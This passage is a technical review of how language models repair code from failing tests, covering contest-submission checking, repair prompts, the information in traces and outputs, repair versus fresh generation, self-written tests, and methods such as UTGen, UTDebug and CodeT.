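3. The submissions ran on the same inputs, and the system flagged any that crashed or gave a different output.
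4. A validator checked the inputs. A model had written it from the problem statement alone, without seeing which inputs had exposed a failure.
5. Where the expected output was in dispute, a larger vote or a brute-force program decided.

The researchers first examined the results from one agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4. It found 729 submissions that failed the same way every time but that AtCoder's tests had missed. To check the vote on each flag, the researchers then collected the outputs of 80 accepted submissions for the same problem.

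| | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Reproducible flags | 729 |
| Withdrawn because the vote of eight was wrong | 125 |
| Withdrawn because the outputs differed only by rounding | 15 |
| Certified as wrong | 589 |

About one in six of the reproducible flags came from a wrong expected output, even though eight accepted human solutions had voted on that output. Of these 125 flags, 123 concerned a single problem. For that problem, the full set of 200 submissions confirmed that the flagged programs were right and the eight voting solutions were wrong. A spot check of a few problems would probably have missed this.

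Xie and colleagues also tested smaller votes and concluded that eight reference solutions were more than enough. One would have caught 92.5% of the 589 wrong programs, and three would have caught all of them. But this test doesn't measure how many correct programs a smaller vote would wrongly flag.

The 589 wrong programs make up 2.9% of the submissions and cover 74 of the 106 problems. Of the wrong programs, 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed. One was supposed to find repeated parts of a text, but returned 0 for "aa" instead of 1. It only started updating its record of the longest repeat at the second row of its table, and the only repeat was in the first row.

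As a further check, a model wrote new solutions to the problems without seeing the expected outputs. In one case, the new solution misread the problem in the same way as the wrong submissions, and a brute-force program exposed the error. The recheck overturned none of the 589 verdicts.

The researchers applied the same checks to four more agents. Together, the five agents found 906 wrong submissions, or 4.4% of the total, including 317 that Codex had not found. The validators had removed another 1,094 candidates because every input that made them fail was forbidden. Without the validators, there would have been more false findings than real ones. Fewer than 4% of any agent's inputs broke the rules, but a single forbidden input can make many correct programs fail. Some of the 1,094 may also fail on permitted inputs, so 906 is a minimum.

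Each validator had to accept all of AtCoder's official inputs and reject an empty input. A different model wrote 416 malformed or forbidden inputs for a sample of the problems, and the validators rejected them all. One researcher checked a sample of 203 of the 906 findings by hand and overturned none.

All of this depended on having accepted human solutions, which someone with a new task does not have. Programs written by models are the obvious substitute, and Xie and colleagues compared the two on newer Codeforces problems. They took 1,795 inputs on which the human solutions agreed and ran model-written programs that had passed each problem's public examples. On 15 of these inputs, more model-written programs agreed on some other output than on the human one, and that other output was wrong every time. Brute force confirmed this for 13 inputs, all from one problem. The other two, from a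 second problem, were too large for brute force, so the researchers analysed the problem instead.

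## Repairing a program from a known failing test

The search has found that the sliding-window program fails on [1, −1] with k = 0, and the oracle has supplied the correct output, 2. The model's chance of fixing the program depends on how much it can learn about the fault from the failure. It may do better to write a new program instead.

### The prompt and the correct repair

Here is a repair prompt for this failure, with the same parts as one in *FLARE* (2026), a paper on feedback for model-written code:

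```text
Task: Given a list of whole numbers and a limit k of at least 0,
return the length of the longest unbroken stretch of the list
whose sum is at most k.
```

Your last attempt failed a test.
Input: nums = [1, -1], k = 0
Expected output: 2
Your output: 1

Your code: (the sliding-window program)

Write a complete, corrected version of the function.
```

No small edit to the sliding window will fix the program, because a correct version has to consider stretches that go over the limit and come back under it.

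One way is to use running totals. The total before the first number is 0, and each number adds to it. The sum of any stretch is the total at its end minus the total just before its start, so the program can check every pair of totals:

```python
def longest_stretch(nums, k):
    totals = [0]
    for x in nums:
        totals.append(totals[-1] + x)
    best = 0
    for i in range(len(totals)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(totals)):
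            if totals[j] - totals[i] <= k:
                best = max(best, j - i)
    return best
```

For [1, −1], the totals are 0, 1 and 0. The first and last differ by 0, which is within the limit, and are two positions apart, so the program returns 2.

The repair makes the program slower. A list of n numbers has n(n + 1)/2 pairs of totals. For 100,000 numbers that is about 5 billion pairs, which take about five seconds to check at a billion pairs a second. The sliding window needs only about 200,000 steps, because each number enters and leaves the window at most once.

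A faster correct program uses binary search to find the best start for each end, which takes about 1.7 million steps for 100,000 numbers. Binary search works because a stretch only needs to start where the running total is higher than all earlier totals, and these record totals are in increasing order. If an earlier total were at least as high, starting there would give a longer stretch with a sum no larger. The failing test does not show that speed matters, because every version is fast on a list of two numbers.

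### What the feedback reveals about the fault

A failing test means that the faulty code ran, put the program into a wrong state and affected the output. It doesn't show where this happened. Adnan and Kuhn compare three kinds of feedback by how much they can reveal about L, the location of the fault:

- The verdict, b, is only "pass" or "fail".
- The output, y, is what the program returned, which the model can compare with the expected output.
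- The trace, τ, records the values that the variables took while the program ran.

The mutual information I(L; b) is the average number of bits by which the verdict reduces uncertainty about L, and the other two are defined in the same way. They satisfy

I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ).

The output gives at least as much information about the fault's location as the verdict does, because anyone who knows the actual and expected outputs can work out the verdict. The full trace gives at least as much information as the output, because it includes the output.

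One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a program has 32 lines and the fault is equally likely to be in any of them, finding it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits. A verdict can supply at most one bit, and often supplies far less. Suppose that there are 1,000 equally likely edits, of which exactly one is right. The model tries one and the test still fails. That leaves 999 possibilities, so the failure has supplied

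log₂(1000/999) ≈ 0.0014 bits.

If there were 1,000 possible edits and each failed guess ruled out one, it would take 500 failed guesses to eliminate half of them. A model rates some edits as more plausible than others, so its guesses aren't random, but very little of the information behind those ratings comes from the test's pass or fail result.

The outputs give more information, but they can mislead. In the example, getting 1 instead of 2 looks like an off-by-one error. Changing `right - left + 1` to `right - left + 2` makes the new test pass, but the program then returns 3 instead of 2 for [1, 2, 3] with k = 3. Re-running the old tests catches this mistake.

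Here is the failed program with its trace written next to the code:

```python
def longest_stretch(nums, k):               # nums = [1, -1], k = 0
    left = total = best = 0
    for right in range(len(nums)):          # right = 0, 1
        total += nums[right]                # total = 1, -1
        while total > k:                    # entered when right = 0
            total -= nums[left]             # total = 0
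            left += 1                       # left = 1
        best = max(best, right - left + 1)  # best = 0, 1
    return best                             # 1
```

The trace shows that the window had already dropped the 1 when the −1 arrived. But every line does what its author intended, so the model still has to infer that dropping the 1 was a mistake.

A trace helps because models make mistakes when they simulate code, and with a trace they can look up the values instead. In principle, a model could work out the trace from the program and the input. But Adnan and Kuhn point out that a model that gets each step right 98% of the time gets 50 steps in a row right only about 36% of the time.

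Bugs that crash a program are often easier to locate than bugs that produce wrong output. *Feedback Over Form* (2026), a study of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, contrasts an error message that gives an undefined variable's name and line number with one that reads "expected 5, got 3". The models fixed undefined names and syntax errors at high rates and wrong outputs at low rates.

### How much each round adds

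Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to four repairs per problem. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The problems came from HumanEval and from MBPP, a set of short, basic Python exercises. Each repair prompt contained the problem, the last program and its error message. This table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over the seven models:

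| | First attempt | 1 repair | 2 repairs | 3 repairs | 4 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164 problems) | 80.1% | 86.8% | 88.7% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
| MBPP (257 problems) | 66.0% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 87.0% | 87.5% |

The first two repairs produced between 76% and 95% of each model's total gain. Stronger models generally repaired more of their failures. Llama 3.1 8B eventually fixed 30% of the HumanEval problems it had failed at first, compared with 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

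Repair rates also varied with the kind of error. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of undefined names, 66% of syntax errors and 45% of wrong answers. This is consistent with feedback being more useful when it points to the fault, although undefined names are also simpler to correct.

These results overstate the benefit of repair, because the same tests supplied the feedback and decided whether the repair had worked. A program that passed those tests but failed on other inputs counted as a success. The first attempt was also based only on the problem description, so some of the gain probably came from the tests clarifying the task. Another reason for Gemini 2.5 Pro's 17-point gain on HumanEval, the largest of the seven, is that its first answers sometimes mixed reasoning with the code, which made the code hard to extract.

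The falling gains fit a pattern described by Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*. They tested 18 models on HumanEval and modelled the effectiveness of attempt t as

E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt),

where E₀ is the share of problems solved at the first attempt and λ is the rate of decay. Most models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, had a λ of about 0.77. Its effectiveness halves after ln 2/λ ≈ 0.9 attempts and falls by 80% after ln 5/λ ≈ 2.1.

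Gains can decay exponentially like this even if the model's debugging ability never changes, because the easier programs get fixed first. For example, if a model had a 60% chance per round of fixing each program in half of its failures, and could never fix the others, the first round would repair 30% of the failures, the second 12% and the third 4.8%. Finding out whether the repair loop itself is holding the model back requires comparing it with starting again.

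### Repairing or starting again

Early work mostly compared repair with making no second attempt. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* reported improvements of up to 12% when unit tests were available, and 2% to 3% on writing database queries without them. But models also succeed more often when they simply try again, so some of the improvement may not come from debugging.

A fairer comparison gives repair and fresh generation the same budget. Let r be the probability that a repair succeeds and c its cost, and let s and d be the success probability and cost of a fresh program. For a single attempt, repair is the better use of money if r/c > s/d. Repair prompts are longer because they include the failed code and the test results. If a repair succeeds 25% of the time but costs twice as much as a fresh program that succeeds 20% of the time, the fresh program is the better use of money.

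Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing programs with writing fresh ones, counting each repair as a program. On APPS, a set of contest and interview problems, GPT-4 did best when it wrote many different programs and repaired each once. Ten programs with one repair each had a pass rate 5% higher than 20 fresh programs, while two programs with ten repairs each had a pass rate 3% lower than 22 fresh ones. Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models were poor at explaining their own mistakes. When people explained the mistakes instead, the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

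A repair loop can also abandon the current program and start again. In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn kept the budget at six attempts but cleared the conversation at a point predicted by the decay curve. Restarting once the predicted effectiveness had dropped by 80%, which took two to five attempts, improved the results of all nine models they report. The gains ranged from 0.4 to 9.1 percentage points, with the largest for Llama 3.1 8B, though some amount to only one or two of the 164 problems. Selection alone would not explain why restarting helped, so continuing to repair the same program probably also makes later attempts less effective.

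Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, investigated that cost with a placebo. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote solutions to 378 MBPP problems that had extra tests. When a program failed, the model received up to eight more attempts under one of four conditions. It got only the original problem, its failed program with a notice that it was wrong, the program with the real test results, or the program and results with an instruction to explain the failure first. The table shows the share of problems solved:

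| Model size | Original problem only | Notice | Test results | Results and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did worse when shown their failed program than when they started again, and adding the test results to the notice of failure didn't measurably help. Verma attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the program in the prompt. Models shown their failed program produced a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started again. Anchoring did less harm when the first program tended to be better. A version of DeepSeek-Coder that solved 20% of the problems at first scored 13.8 points lower when shown its failed program, while the largest Qwen model, which solved 71% at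 first, scored 1.9 points lower.

The content of the feedback did matter in *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026), which used even smaller models and also required each repaired program to pass hidden tests. The experiment covered 290 cases in which none of eight earlier programs had passed the visible tests, and the model got four more attempts at each case. It solved 26 cases when it wrote fresh programs, 8 when it saw only its failed program, and 11 when it saw the failed program with generic filler text. When it saw the failed program with the results of running it, it solved 26, so real test results made up for the harm of showing the failed code but gave no advantage over starting again.

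These results are for tiny models, and larger ones can gain something even from vague feedback. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) repeated an earlier comparison of feedback types and found that test results led to the highest overall repair success rate, 66.6%. Less detailed "simple" feedback was competitive and did slightly better on HumanEval.

Arimbur's comparison on HumanEval favoured repair for the stronger models. Each model had five attempts, either as one program with up to four repairs or as five separate programs:

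| Model | With repairs | Separate programs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, the units of text that determine cost. That saving is partly artificial, because the repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, while the other method apparently generated all five programs every time. The model's randomness setting also differed between the methods. The largest difference in the table is only about six problems.

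### Traces compared with fresh programs

In a November 2026 paper, Adnan and Kuhn test whether traces make repair worthwhile. Their method, Breakpoint Debugging, writes the values from the first failing test next to each line of the program, as in the trace above. It shortens long sequences, and it uses traces only for wrong answers because a crash already shows where it occurred.

Adnan and Kuhn ran four Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. A standard loop first gave each model one attempt and up to five repairs per task. Wrong answers made up 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench (1,140 realistic programming tasks), 93% on LiveCodeBench and all 40 on HumanEval. Adnan and Kuhn then retried the tasks with wrong answers using two methods, each with up to six attempts per task. One was a new loop with traces, starting from a new program. The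 other generated six separate programs without feedback.

| Benchmark | Unsolved cases, all four models | Solved by fresh programs | Solved with one trace | Solved with traces of all failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 (22.4%) | 299 (29.5%) | 261 (25.7%) |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 (50.0%) | 21 (52.5%) | 18 (45.0%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 (6.5%) | 22 (4.9%) | 20 (4.5%) |

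For traces on BigCodeBench, the paper's abstract gives 26.7% instead of 29.5%. The 26.7% figure is wrong if it is meant as the overall rate, because each of the four models repaired at least 27.1% of its cases. The individual counts add up to 299, which also matches the final accuracy the paper reports.

Six fresh programs solved 22.4% of the BigCodeBench cases that six attempts in a repair loop had not, so a loop can use up its attempts on an unlucky first program. One fresh program solved 9.4% of these cases. If every case had the same 9.4% chance on each try, six tries would have solved about 45%, so the model must have been failing the same cases repeatedly.

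This repetition got worse as the models grew. Fresh programs solved 26% of the smallest model's unsolved cases and 16% of the largest model's, while repairs using traces solved between 27% and 33% for every model. Traces also made the models less likely to resubmit an identical program, reducing the share of such repeats on BigCodeBench from 28% to 8%.

Traces didn't help on LiveCodeBench. Many failures there occurred on hidden tests, where the model learned only that a test had failed and got no trace. But traces barely helped on the visible tests either. The final programs passed all the visible tests in 27.8% of cases with the standard loop and 28.5% with the loop that included traces. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that contest failures more often come from a wrong algorithm or a misread condition, in which case the trace shows the program correctly carrying out the wrong idea. They did not classify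 the failures to check this, but the stretch program fits their explanation, since its trace contains no miscalculated value.

The repair loop's advantage on BigCodeBench may also come partly from its access to the tests that decided success, since the fresh programs were written without them. Over the whole benchmark, including tasks solved earlier, the advantage was modest, at 78.4% compared with 76.8%. Adnan and Kuhn ran each setup only once, with a single family of models from 2024.

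A trace makes each prompt longer, so it reduces total token use only if the loop needs fewer calls. If each call uses ρ times as many tokens, the number of calls must fall by a fraction greater than 1 − 1/ρ. On BigCodeBench, ρ was 1.15, so calls had to fall by more than 13%. They fell by 16%, and total token use was 3.9% lower than with the standard loop. On LiveCodeBench, token use rose by 16.7%. Showing traces for every failing test used many more tokens and solved fewer tasks, perhaps because the models attended less to long traces.

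Traces had a larger effect in *TraceCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses three model-based agents. One inserts print statements, another uses the resulting log to plan a repair, and the third edits the code. The system also records failed repairs and can return to the version that passed the most tests if a change makes things worse. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it solved 89.0% of BigCodeBench problems, compared with 78.5% without the print statements and 53.8% without any repair.

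*TraceCoder* solved 82% of ClassEval, a set of 100 tasks that each require a whole class with several functions that work together. Gemini solved 54% when it wrote six separate programs for each task, and 58% when it wrote 15, which used about as many tokens as the repair system. On the shorter HumanEval problems with extra tests, *TraceCoder* solved 98.2%, compared with 96.3% for six programs.

One likely reason for the larger gap on ClassEval is that repair can keep the parts that already work. If a program has ten independent functions and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, a fresh program is correct only 11% of the time, and at least one of six fresh programs is correct 49% of the time. If tests showed which functions were wrong, and the model could rewrite those without disturbing the others, six rounds would produce a correct program 99.9% of the time. Real functions depend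 on one another, so the actual advantage is smaller. As in Arimbur's study, the tests used for feedback also decided success, and the model did not have that feedback when it wrote the fresh programs.

### Stronger models

The strongest models in these experiments date from 2025, and repair seems to become more useful as models improve, partly because stronger models use feedback better. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) compared two models trained to reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, with two that were not, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini. The reasoning models kept improving their code over many rounds of repair, while the other two often stopped making progress after one or two.

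Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026), in *From Failing to Passing*, found a similar difference when models used one failing test to repair their solutions to contest and interview problems. A single repair attempt fixed 2% to 5% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 6% to 8% of those of Codestral, a 22-billion-parameter model. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 20% to 28% of its failures, even though it had solved far more problems initially and had only the harder ones left.

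Rewriting the task description worked better than repairing the code. Akli and colleagues had a model rephrase descriptions according to general rules, such as replacing mathematical symbols with plain English, without adding any information. Haiku then solved 28% to 36% of the problems it had failed, without seeing any test results. This suggests that many failures came from misunderstanding the task. But some of the gain may have come from the second attempt itself, because the experiment had no control in which Haiku tried again with the original description.

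A restart can keep the failing test. The restarts in *The Debugging Decay Index* used only the original problem statement, which for the stretch problem would probably lead to another sliding-window solution. A prompt with the original task and the failing test, but without the failed program, would show the model that negative numbers matter and give it no faulty code to imitate.

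## Repairing a program from tests the model writes itself

The repairs in the last section started from a failing test with a known correct answer. Usually the program passes the few tests that came with the task, and no failing test shows that it is wrong. A model can then write more tests itself, run the program on them and repair it if one fails. This requires no outside source of correct answers, but the model's tests may be as faulty as the code.

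### Two kinds of bad test

A test the model writes itself can miss the fault. For example, the sliding-window program passes `assert longest_stretch([2, 2], 3) == 1`, so a repair loop that relied on this test would accept the faulty program.

A self-written test can also have the wrong expected output. Suppose a model has written the correct version of the program, which compares running totals, but uses a sliding window to work out the expected outputs for its tests. It might write `assert longest_stretch([1, -1], 0) == 1`. The program correctly returns 2, so it fails the test. If the model then changes the program to pass, it will break correct code.

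In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) measured how often this kind of error occurs. They had four models write ten tests for each HumanEval and MBPP problem from the description alone, then checked the tests against the benchmarks' correct solutions. On HumanEval, 97.6% of GPT-4o's inputs were valid and 89.8% of its expected outputs were right, but only 59.2% of its ten-test suites had no wrong outputs. If the wrong outputs had been spread randomly, that figure would have been about 34% (0.898^10), so they must cluster on certain problems, probably the ones GPT-4o misread.

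A correct program fails every test with a wrong expected output, if the input has only one right answer. This makes false alarms common when the model is good at the task. GPT-4o's first program was correct on 87.8% of the HumanEval problems with extra tests. If 41% of its test suites contain a wrong expected output, whether or not the program is correct, then a correct program fails its suite on 36% of the problems, while a wrong program can fail on at most 12%. About three quarters of all failures would then be false alarms. The clustering probably makes the real share smaller, but Chen, Tao and colleagues still found more false alarms than genuine failures on both benchmarks.

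When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per problem instead of ten, the share of its test suites without a wrong output fell to 48.2%.

### What self-written tests did to the code

Chen, Tao and colleagues then let each model repair its programs for two rounds, either with the benchmark's own tests or with the ten tests it had written. The model saw the input, the expected output and the program's output for each failure. The table shows the share of HumanEval problems solved, graded with the extra tests:

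| Model | First program | After repair, benchmark's tests | After repair, own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% |

All four models improved with reliable tests and got worse with tests they wrote themselves. Using its own tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about 16 fewer correct programs out of 164 than it started with.

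In one of its failures, GPT-4o first wrote a correct version of `can_arrange`, which finds the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it. But one of the tests it wrote expected 1 where the right answer was 4, and GPT-4o abandoned its correct reading of the task to satisfy that test.

Giving GPT-4o and Claude the details of a failure did more harm than telling them only that their program had failed. With only the verdict, both ended at 86.6%, below their first attempts but above their results with details. In the last section, the expected output could only help a model locate a fault, but that assumes the output is right. If it is wrong, the details give the model a specific mistake to copy.

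On 450 harder problems from LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's first programs were correct only 46.0% of the time, so a failed test was more likely to mean a wrong program. One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the explanation after it fits only this reading. Two rounds of repair raised GPT-4o's score to 49.1% when it was told only whether the program passed, and to 48.0% when it was also given details. The other three models still gained nothing or got worse, mostly because they broke their solutions to easy problems.

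Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried leaving out the expected outputs. The model received a test input and the values of the variables as the program ran, and had to decide for itself whether anything was wrong. On LiveCodeBench, this raised all four models' scores, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points. On the other benchmarks the results were mixed. The method's main advantage is that it rarely makes results much worse.

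In another approach, *TDD-Agent* (2026), the model first analyses why a test failed and may then change the program, the test or both. This could have prevented the failure on `can_arrange`, but the model can also wrongly change a test that had found a real fault in the program.

### Finding a fault that no test has shown

Those four models date from 2024, and current ones predict outputs more accurately. Bansal and colleagues tested newer models in early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their benchmark, VIBEPASS, has 173 wrong programs for 76 problems, most of them hard. They started with 1,055 contest problems and kept 170 that at least two of three older models had failed to solve. They collected 2,184 solutions and chose wrong ones that passed many official tests but differed in which tests they failed. Half of the chosen programs pass at least 71% of the official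 tests.

In the first task, the model sees the problem and the program, learns that the program is wrong, and writes one test to expose the fault. The results show a large difference between writing a valid input and writing a useful one:

| Model | Input is valid | Input exposes the fault | Expected output is also right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 90.2% | 72.8% | 72.3% |
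| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.4% | 63.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 92.5% | 57.8% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.6% | 31.8% | 26.0% |
| Average of 12 models | 86.4% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On average, 86.4% of the inputs were valid but only 63.8% exposed the fault. A valid input only has to follow the rules in the problem statement. An input that exposes the fault also has to reach a case the program handles wrongly, so the model has to work out what the program's author overlooked. Opus 4.6 wrote fewer valid inputs than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but exposed two and a half times as many faults.

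When the models found an input that exposed the fault, they predicted the correct output 96% of the time, compared with about 90% for valid inputs in general. Perhaps a model that identifies a program's error has already determined the correct behavior.

Bansal and colleagues also ran a version in which the model was not told that the program was wrong. It had to judge this first, and wrote a test only if it suspected a fault. On average, the models recognized 71.4% of the programs as wrong, and only 49.9% of all attempts produced a correct test that exposed the fault. Every program in the benchmark is wrong, so a model that called everything faulty would get a perfect score for judgement. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often these models would call a correct program wrong, which was the main problem on HumanEval.

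### Repair in VIBEPASS

In the second task, the model had to repair the wrong program so that it passed every official test. It always knew that the program was wrong, and worked under one of three conditions:

- It received no test.
- It first wrote its own test and then made the repair.
- It received a test from the first task.

Bansal and colleagues treat the third kind of test as coming from outside, but a language model wrote it and it could be wrong. The quality of these tests varied from model to model, so each model probably received one that it had written earlier in a separate request. The table shows the average share of successful repairs for 11 of the 12 models:

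| | No test | Self-written test | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 47.6% | 41.6% | 45.9% |
| Cases where both tests were valid and exposed the fault | 63.9% | 64.2% | 57.8% |

Over all cases, the models did best with no test, and writing a test first lowered the success rate by six points. Only 54.7% of the self-written tests were both correct and able to expose the fault, and the rest probably led the model to look for the fault in the wrong place. Writing a new program from scratch worked about as well as repairing without a test. With every problem weighted equally, the models solved 60.4% of the problems with new programs and 58.6% with repairs.

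The second row covers between 32 and 115 cases per model, with a median of 89. The figures for all cases include a success rate of exactly 24.0%, which is impossible with 173 programs, so they seem to come from about 200. If the cases in the second row made up about 45% of the total, the success rate on the remaining cases was roughly 34% without a test and 23% with a self-written one. So a good test made almost no difference, and the success rate fell because of the cases where at least one of the tests was bad.

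### Why a good test added so little

The results with no test and with a valid self-written test differed by only 0.3 points. The experiment left out much of what a failing input is used for, so this small difference is weaker evidence against debugging from such inputs than it seems.

A failing test normally shows that a program is wrong and gives a clue about why. In VIBEPASS the model was told that the program was wrong, but someone with a new program that passes its visible tests doesn't have that information. When the models had to decide for themselves, they judged 29% of the wrong programs to be correct. A failing test would have mattered most in those cases, because without one no repair would have started.

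A self-written test also has limited value as a clue, because it contains only what the model could already work out from the problem and the program. Bansal and colleagues prompted the models to come up with the test internally before repairing the program, apparently without running anything. An input found by a fuzzer, or an output from running the code, can give a model information it had not worked out.

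The comparison also excludes most of the cases where a good test would have given the model new information. The second row of the table includes only cases in which the model twice wrote a test that exposed the fault. It must have understood the fault fairly well both times, and a model that understands a fault can often repair it without a test. The success rate with no test was 63.9% on these cases, compared with 47.6% overall.

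The six-point drop in success rate caused by a valid outside test is harder to explain. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a model's own test fits its current line of reasoning better. Eight of the 12 models did better with their own test than with the outside one. But the difference varied widely between models and each experiment ran only once, so I would not rely on the six-point figure.

### Training a model to write useful tests

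Smaller and older models often find an input that breaks the program but can't say what the right answer is. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, trained models to do both. Their method, UTGen, makes its training data from ordinary programming problems that come with a correct solution:

1. A model changes the correct solution to introduce an error.
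2. A model writes several inputs for the problem.
3. The system runs both programs and keeps the inputs on which their outputs differ. The correct program's output becomes the expected output.
4. A model writes an explanation of why that output is right.
5. The model in training learns to produce the input, the explanation and the output from the problem description and the faulty program.

The explanation comes before the output in the training examples, so the trained model learns to reason its way to an answer.

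Prasad and colleagues tested UTGen on 170 wrong solutions to MBPP problems, each of which passed between 50% and 95% of its tests. They compared it with two ways of prompting a model without UTGen's training: asking for any valid test without showing the program, and showing the program and asking for a test it would fail.

| Model and method | Input breaks the program | Expected output right | Both |
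|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, any valid test | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, asked to break the program | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, UTGen | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, any valid test | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, asked to break the program | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, UTGen | 56.1% | 59.2% | 34.7% |

The small model shows the same trade-off as the model trained in *ATGen*. Asking it to break the program raised the share of inputs that did so by 13.5 points but lowered the share of correct outputs by 16.5, so the number of usable tests barely rose. Asking the larger model to break the program did not lower its share of correct outputs, and training raised both shares.

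Even after training, the 7-billion-parameter model predicted the correct output for only 48% of the inputs that broke the program, and the 32-billion-parameter model for 62%. The models in VIBEPASS did so for 96%, on harder problems. The two benchmarks are not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that finding the fault is now harder for strong models than predicting the output. Small models, which many people use because they are cheap, still do both poorly.

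### Repairing with unreliable tests

Prasad and colleagues also built a repair loop, UTDebug, that expects some of its tests to be wrong. It takes two precautions.

The first is a vote on each expected output. The model answers the same test input eight times, and the most common answer becomes the expected output. The system discards the test if no answer gets about half of the votes. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. If an answer needs five of the eight votes, the system discards 23% of the tests, and 77% of the remaining tests are right. Voting removes occasional mistakes, but, like a vote among programs, it reinforces a mistake that appears in most of the answers.

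In addition to running code that a model has written for the problem, *DuET* (2026) has a model step through pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English) and combines the results in a weighted vote. Coding errors affect only the first method, and arithmetic errors made while stepping through the pseudocode affect only the second, but a misreading of the problem can affect both.

UTDebug's second precaution is to undo repairs that don't help. In each round the model writes three tests and uses one of them as feedback for a repair. The system keeps the repaired program only if it passes more of the three tests than the earlier version did. This reduces the damage a single wrong test can do, because a program changed to satisfy it will usually fail the others.

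Both precautions helped. On 325 wrong MBPP programs, the 7-billion-parameter model with UTGen's tests repaired 37.5% in three rounds, compared with 26.2% without the vote and 34.4% without the option to go back. The vote mattered much less for tests written without seeing the program, where it raised the repair rate from 30.8% to 34.8%, presumably because the answers to those tests were easier to predict.

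On the 170 harder programs, the results after three rounds were:

| Feedback | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| No tests, model criticizes its own code | 16.5% | 32.9% |
| Any valid tests | 17.1% | 22.9% |
| Tests from a model asked to break the program | 24.1% | 40.6% |
| UTGen's tests | 29.4% | 45.3% |

For the larger model, tests written without regard to the program were worse than no tests. Such tests often miss the fault, and the loop then accepts the faulty program and stops. On these programs, UTGen's lead was more than 12 points over using no tests, and 4.7 points, or eight programs, over simply asking the model to break the program. The paper's abstract wrongly gives the 12-point figure as the lead over other ways of generating tests.

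Unlike in VIBEPASS, self-written tests clearly helped here. One reason may be that UTDebug ran the program on the tests, checked the answers by voting and rejected bad changes. Another may be that its models were weaker, so a concrete failure may have helped them more. But every starting program in these experiments was wrong too, so they don't show how many correct programs UTDebug would have broken. They therefore don't overturn the results of Chen, Tao and colleagues, who started with whatever programs the models wrote, correct or not.

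### Using the tests to choose a program

Wrong tests do less harm if the system uses them only to choose between programs. In a repair loop, one wrong expected output can make the model rewrite a correct program. If the system instead ranks many programs by how many tests they pass, every correct program fails the wrong test, and the ranking changes only if some wrong program passes it.

Prasad and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B write ten programs for each HumanEval problem, and chose the one that passed the most tests from UTGen. This raised the share of problems solved from 81.6% with a single program to 88.0%.

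Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, introduced a method that also counts how many programs agree. The model writes 100 programs and up to 500 tests for a problem, and the system runs every program on every test. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group. A group's score is

(number of programs in the group) × (number of tests they pass),

and the system submits a program from the group with the highest score. Two programs that pass the same three tests would score 6, and beat a single program that passes four.

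One HumanEval task was to check that every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests. A group of 30 programs that mishandled a number equal to the threshold passed 226, because some of the tests contained the same mistake. Choosing by tests passed alone would have selected the wrong group, but the correct group scored higher, 13,298 to 6,780, when the number of programs was multiplied by the number of tests passed.

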